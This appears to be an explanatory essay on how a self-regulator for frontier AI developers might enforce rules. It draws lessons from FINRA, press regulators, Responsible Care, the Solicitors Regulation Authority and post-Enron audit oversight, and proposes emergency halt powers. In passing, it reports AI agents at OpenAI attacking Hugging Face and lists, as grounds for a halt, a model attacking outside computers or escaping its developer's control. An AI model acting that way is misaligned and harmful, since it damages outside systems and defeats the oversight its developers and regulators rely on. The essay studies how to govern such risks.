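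CAISI could not supply the power to inspect, because it does not have that power itself. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the executive order on frontier models asks developers to submit their models for voluntary review. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, leaving the office without a permanent head. A self-regulator that needed CAISI's result to finish an inspection would be exposed to changes of staff or policy in Washington.

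The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023, could provide a second opinion. METR already partners with it and gives technical help to the European Commission's AI Office. But the institute also depends on developers' cooperation, and Congress would be unlikely to let a foreign government's test decide whether an American company could release a model.

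Government testers may also have a conflict of interest, because a government that wants a powerful cyber model for its intelligence agencies may be reluctant to delay it. A self-regulator should therefore treat classified tests as extra evidence and keep enough expertise of its own to reach a verdict without them.

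## What happens when a firm or the self-regulator fails

Suppose the inspector gives Alder, the invented developer with the badly designed biological test, 30 days to change its method, and Alder ignores her. A self-regulator with powers like FINRA's could respond in five steps of increasing severity:

1. Correction: it orders Alder to repeat the test properly and publish the result.
2. Added monitoring: an outside monitor attends Alder's release decisions, at Alder's expense.
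3. Fine: Alder pays a penalty.
4. Suspension: Alder may not release new models for a set period.
5. Expulsion: Alder loses its membership.

The regulator does not have to start at the bottom. FINRA normally bars a broker who refuses to testify, even for a first offence.

A panel led by a professional hearing officer decides FINRA's contested cases. The losing side can appeal to a council inside FINRA, and a penalised firm can then appeal to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. An appeal to the SEC puts fines and suspensions on hold. Since the *Alpine* ruling, a firm facing expulsion can also stay in business until the SEC has reviewed the decision. In England, the Solicitors Regulation Authority can fine most solicitors up to £25,000 itself, but only a separate tribunal can strike a solicitor off, and appeals from its decisions go to the High Court.

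A fine can wait years for an appeal without much harm, but if an appeal suspended an order to hold back a dangerous model, the firm could release the model before the case was decided. An AI statute should therefore let appeals delay punishments but not safety orders, which would need a review within days.

### Why expulsion frightens brokers but not newspapers

A broker-dealer that FINRA expels loses most of its business, because the law bars non-members from most securities trading. But a newspaper expelled from a press self-regulator can keep publishing, because it doesn't need anyone's permission to publish.

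Impress expelled Unity News Network in October 2022, the first time since the Leveson Inquiry that a British press regulator had expelled a publisher over editorial content. *Impress kicks out Unity News Network over Covid vaccine and Ukraine coverage* (Maher, 2022) reports that Impress found a systemic breach of its code in the site's articles and tweets. But the site had already refused to answer the findings and given notice that it was leaving. IPSO had ended two memberships in 2016, both because the publishers had not submitted their annual statements.

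The Muslim news site 5Pillars left before Impress could enforce a ruling. It gave notice in June 2024, after Impress had found that one of its podcasts encouraged hatred. Impress later ruled against a second episode, but by then 5Pillars did not have to carry out the sanctions (InPublishing, *Impress confirms breach of code*). The episode was still online when Maher described the departure in *Muslim news site 5Pillars quits regulator for religious reasons*.

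A voluntary AI body would have the same problem. If SAFA expelled a developer, its inspectors would lose access to the company that most needed watching. SAFA could use contracts to keep a departing developer subject to any investigation already under way, but stricter exit terms would make some developers less willing to join.

### FINRA's record

FINRA fined firms and individuals $74.2 million in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It took back another $3.4 million in improper profits (disgorgement). The table combines the two amounts to match the earlier figures in FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

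| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines and disgorgement ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 | 77.6 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Firms suspended | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 | 187 |
| People suspended | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |

FINRA uses its heaviest penalties mainly on people. It reports that in 2025 it suspended or barred 422 individuals but only five firms. It also reports ordering $17.1 million in restitution to customers and referring 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or the police.

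One large case can distort the yearly total of fines. A $26 million fine on the trading app Robinhood made up about a third of the 2025 total. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* cites a law firm's count of 431 cases that year, down 22 percent. The lawyer behind the count thinks FINRA increasingly prefers to have firms fix less serious problems. That may be sensible, or it may mean FINRA has become more lenient. The number of penalties doesn't show which, because it also falls when more firms follow the rules.

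### IPSO's record, and why two percentages differ

IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors' Code breaches in 2025*. It investigated 555, of which it upheld 53 and rejected 62. Publishers settled 193 with the complainant, and complainants dropped 56. IPSO set aside the other 191 because it was already investigating a "lead" complaint about the same matter. It has never opened a standards investigation, which it must do before it can fine a publisher, so it has never imposed a fine.

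IPSO says that 68 percent of its investigations ended favourably for the complainant. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* puts the success rate below 4 percent. Both figures count the same 246 successes (53 upheld complaints and 193 settlements). IPSO divides them by 364 investigations, after leaving out 191 duplicates. The Panel divides them by the 6,284 complaints that IPSO rejected or assessed during the year. The trade article *IPSO Annual Report* accounts for the other 250 complaints, which were still open or handled in other ways, such as by giving advice.

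IPSO's figure is flattering because it counts every settlement as a win and leaves out everyone whose complaint IPSO never investigated. In a post republished by Inforrm, Hacked Off argues that exhausted complainants often accept token remedies, and says that almost a thousand people gave up. But the Panel's figure makes IPSO look worse than it should, because hundreds of people can complain about one article. The Spectator, for example, attracted 469 complaints about seven articles.

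IPSO does not always fine repeat offenders. It found 12 breaches by the Telegraph's titles in 2025, including two over a false claim that one in 12 people in London was an illegal migrant, but the Telegraph paid no fine.

The Jewish Chronicle came closest to a standards investigation. IPSO noticed a pattern of upheld complaints there in 2019, trained the staff and ended its active monitoring in February 2023. In September 2024, the paper removed a series of articles about the war in Gaza that other news outlets said a freelance had fabricated. IPSO again considered a standards investigation but chose to oversee the paper's own reforms. It said the paper had acted quickly, apologised and tightened its checks on freelances, according to InPublishing's *IPSO statement on editorial practices at the Jewish Chronicle*.

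IPSO upheld no complaints against the Jewish Chronicle in 2024, so its complaint figures showed no sign of the year's biggest failure. This is a good reason for a self-regulator to investigate based on evidence other than complaints too.

Sir Bill Jeffrey, a retired civil servant who reviewed IPSO in 2023, defended its patient approach. Tobitt (2023), in *Nearly ten years on IPSO looks unlikely to launch standards investigation*, reports that he found no sign that publishers improperly influenced decisions on complaints. But he thought IPSO was now unlikely to use the "nuclear button" of a standards investigation, and he noted that it had no penalty between that and a ruling on a single breach. He suggested letting it fine a publisher for one serious breach. The Press Recognition Panel's *New report* (2024) attributes the lack of deterrence to capture by publishers. IPSO has not ruled out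 an investigation, and its *Board Minutes* (2025) record that it had selected nine people who could serve on a panel if needed.

Impress hasn't fined anyone either, though it told the Press Recognition Panel in April 2025 that it would in an appropriate case. By the end of 2022 it had opened four investigations into systemic breaches, two of which led to sanctions. Fines would be a weak threat to most of its members, since the maximum for a site with a turnover of £100,000 would be £1,000. Impress can order a publisher to apologise, which IPSO can't, but its record gives little support to the idea that state recognition by itself produces tough enforcement.

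### Responsible Care

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association later adopted Responsible Care, a programme of codes on safety and pollution that its members had to follow. Companies joined to restore public trust, but the association did not punish members that ignored the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used government data on toxic releases from about 3,600 plants, owned by 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared members with non-members, allowing for each plant's size and products. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Lenox told the *Duke Chronicle*, a student newspaper, that taking part cost companies little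 and that the programme had no way of enforcing its rules (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

Companies with worsening pollution may have been keener to join Responsible Care, in which case the programme itself might not have slowed their progress. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tries to correct for this by using factors that affected whether a company joined but should not have affected its pollution directly. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, it found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

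The most likely explanation is that membership gave companies a better reputation whether or not they cut pollution. The programme introduced outside certification in 2005, but this did not make members' emissions fall any faster relative to other plants'. The research doesn't prove that penalties would have worked, because nobody could compare Responsible Care with a version that had them. But it is a strong reason for caution about AI schemes without penalties, such as the White House's September commitments.

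### The Nasdaq pricing scandal

In the early 1990s the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, owned the Nasdaq stock market and regulated the dealers who traded on it. Share prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Dealers earned the difference between what they paid for a share and the higher price at which they sold it.

The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined 1991 quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths of a dollar, such as 1/8 or 3/8. Dealers in similar stocks on the New York exchanges used all the eighths. By avoiding odd eighths, Nasdaq dealers kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. For an investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares, that gap cost at least $250, when it might have been $125.

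Christie and Schultz could not observe an agreement but thought the pattern was hard to explain without one. When newspapers reported their findings in May 1994, dealers in Microsoft and several other large stocks suddenly began using odd eighths, and the gaps in those stocks narrowed by nearly half. Investigators later heard recordings of dealers pressing one another to keep the gaps wide.

The SEC's 1996 report found that the NASD had known about the pricing convention for years without properly investigating it. Meanwhile, it had worked hard to discipline firms whose fast trading through the small-order system was costing the dealers money. A regulator can bring many enforcement cases and still serve the interests of the firms it regulates. An AI body that often fined start-ups for late paperwork but never questioned its largest members would deserve suspicion for the same reason.

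The SEC censured the NASD and made it promise to spend another $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years. The NASD put regulation into a separate subsidiary, gave the public more board seats, and later sold Nasdaq. The government was able to keep the self-regulator and force it to change because the SEC had the legal power to do so and academics had supplied evidence the NASD could not explain away.

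### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA and the NASD regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years while he ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, using new investors' money to pay earlier ones. Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, ran the fraud through his investment-advice business, which the SEC regulated and FINRA did not. After the scheme collapsed in December 2008, a committee that FINRA appointed accepted that this split in regulation limited what the examiners could do, but found that they had missed facts worth following up.

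FINRA had less excuse in the case of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a bank in Antigua. His American brokerage was a FINRA member. The same committee found that at least five sources warned the self-regulator between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be a fraud. Staff doubted that the certificates were securities and did not pursue the warnings far enough.

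The SEC missed both frauds too. It received repeated complaints about Madoff over 16 years, and its examiners in Texas suspected as early as 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme. Having two layers of regulators did not help much, because each looked at its own part of the business and neither traced money that moved between them.

FINRA then set up a whistleblower office and a fraud unit. Congress did not replace it, and defrauded investors could not recover their losses from it because courts generally protect self-regulators from lawsuits over their regulatory work. An AI self-regulator could make a similar mistake if its staff decided a warning about stolen model weights was a matter for the police. It should have to pass on any credible warning, even one it thinks is outside its powers.

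### Axiom Ince

Axiom Ince, a London law firm, grew quickly in 2023 by buying two larger firms. That August the Solicitors Regulation Authority suspended its managing partner over missing client money, and in October it closed the firm. More than £60 million was missing, and about 1,400 people lost their jobs.

The Legal Services Board commissioned an independent review from a Belfast law firm. The review concluded in October 2024 that the Authority had not acted adequately, effectively or efficiently, and had missed chances to spot the danger. The Authority should have asked where the money came from when a small firm suddenly bought bigger ones. The Legal Services Board then began enforcement action and gave the Authority binding directions on protecting clients.

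Solicitors pay for the Authority's compensation fund, which covers many losses of this kind. In 2024 the Authority tripled each solicitor's contribution to £90 and raised each firm's from £660 to £2,220, so honest solicitors paid for a failure they had not caused and could not have prevented.

The Legal Services Board could correct the Authority without closing it, but it acted after the money had gone. A supervisor of AI developers would need to test the self-regulator's work before a disaster, for example by repeating a sample of its inspections each year.

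### Auditors after Enron

American auditors largely regulated themselves until 2002. Large accounting firms reviewed one another's work every three years, and a board funded by the profession oversaw the reviews. No large firm had ever failed one. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report that became public weeks after Andersen's client Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden huge debts, and Andersen had approved its accounts while Enron paid it more for consulting than for auditing.

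The profession's oversight board voted to disband in January 2002. That summer, after an even larger accounting fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The new board employs its own inspectors instead of relying on competing firms to review each other. In 2023, its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined. They deliberately choose riskier audits, so this figure doesn't represent all audits, but it contrasts sharply with the decades of clean reports from peer reviewers.

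The government had less success with the firm itself. Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents. The firm was convicted and collapsed in 2002, leaving only four large audit firms, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, prosecutors settled for $456 million instead of putting the firm on trial, partly because they feared losing another large audit firm.

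AI oversight has the same weakness. Hospitals, banks and government agencies would suffer if a regulator shut down one of a dozen frontier developers, so developers might reasonably doubt that it would do so. A ban on one model, or on an executive who hid a test result, is a more believable threat than expulsion.

### Which sanctions could stop a model in time?

| Sanction | Could it stop a release? | Could it stop a training run? |
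|---|---|---|
| Correction order | Only if the developer obeys | Only if the developer obeys |
| Added monitoring | No, but it gives earlier warning | No, but it gives earlier warning |
| Fine | Only if it would cost more than delay | Only if it would cost more than stopping |
| Suspension | Yes, if it is binding and immediate | Yes, if it covers training as well as release |
| Expulsion | Too slow, because of the review it requires | Too slow, and useless if outsiders may still train |

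A fine deters a developer that weighs only the money when

*chance of being caught × fine > profit from breaking the rule.*

Suppose Alder would earn an extra $200 million by skipping three months of tests and has a 50 percent chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $400 million for Alder to expect a loss from skipping them. The maximum fines in California and New York are far below that. The European Union's limit of 3 percent of turnover would be enough if Alder's turnover were $15 billion, since the fine could then reach $450 million.

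Even a large fine comes too late after a catastrophe. Madoff's victims got back most of the money they invested because a court-appointed trustee could trace and recover it. Nobody could restore what the victims of an engineered pandemic lost, and the developer would probably go bankrupt before it had paid for the damage. The threat of punishment also does little to deter executives who believe their model is safe, and they may take a risk that nobody who understood it would accept.

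The regulator therefore has to stop the dangerous act itself. If customers use a model over the internet, the regulator can order the developer to delay release or switch off access. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, so an order must come before publication. The law would have to require developers to give notice, perhaps two weeks, before publishing a frontier model's weights.

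Suspending releases would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were operating inside the company. The regulator would have needed an order that covered research and training. Pausing a training run delays the developer but loses little work, because developers regularly save a copy of the model during training and can resume from it. If Alder's computers cost $2 billion a year, a three-day pause would waste about $16 million.

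The developer's own engineers would be the quickest to act. Its framework should name who can stop a run at any hour and what must trigger a stop. Orders from outside the firm are for cases where those engineers don't notice the danger or their managers overrule them.

### The emergency power the state would have to keep

A self-regulator could recommend an emergency stop, but a federal agency should order it, partly because of the constitutional limits on private enforcement. The agency may also know about a threat that it can't disclose to a private body, and it must be able to act when the self-regulator is slow, captured or wrong.

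Existing regulators offer good precedents for acting first and hearing objections afterwards. The SEC can suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days without a prior hearing. The Solicitors Regulation Authority can take control of a firm's files and client money at once, and the firm then has eight days to challenge the decision in the High Court.

An AI statute could let the supervisor halt a release, a model's use or a training run for ten days if it had good evidence that:

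- the model was attacking outside computers or escaping its developer's control
- someone had stolen its weights
- it had passed a danger threshold without the required safeguards
- the developer was refusing to let inspectors see the evidence.

The agency would have to give written reasons, classified if necessary, and go to court to extend the halt. Its orders would also have to bind the data centres that supply the computing power, in case the developer refused to comply.

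These limits matter because a government can misuse an emergency power. A president could punish a developer in an unrelated dispute by issuing an order like the one that froze Anthropic's models in June. A short time limit and a judge would make an improper order harder to sustain, but they would not remove that risk.

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy argued in the Washington Examiner in September that a federal supervisor should review serious AI sanctions before they take effect. He is right about fines and expulsions. In an emergency, the supervisor could meet his concern by issuing the order itself, since there would then be no private decision to review.

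Hoefer also wants any compulsory self-regulator to expire after five years unless Congress renews it. Expiry would force lawmakers to examine the self-regulator's record, as they did for auditors only after Enron. But if Congress failed to act, developers could end up with no regulator, and developers that disliked the rules would only have to lobby for delay. A safer version would transfer the self-regulator's powers to the supervisor on the expiry date.

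The supervisor would need a similar fallback if the self-regulator failed before then. The Legal Services Act allows the Legal Services Board, as a last resort, to have someone else take over a failing regulator's work. The AI supervisor should be able to take over inspections, keep the engineers on their existing salaries and continue collecting the industry's fees while it replaces the self-regulator's board.
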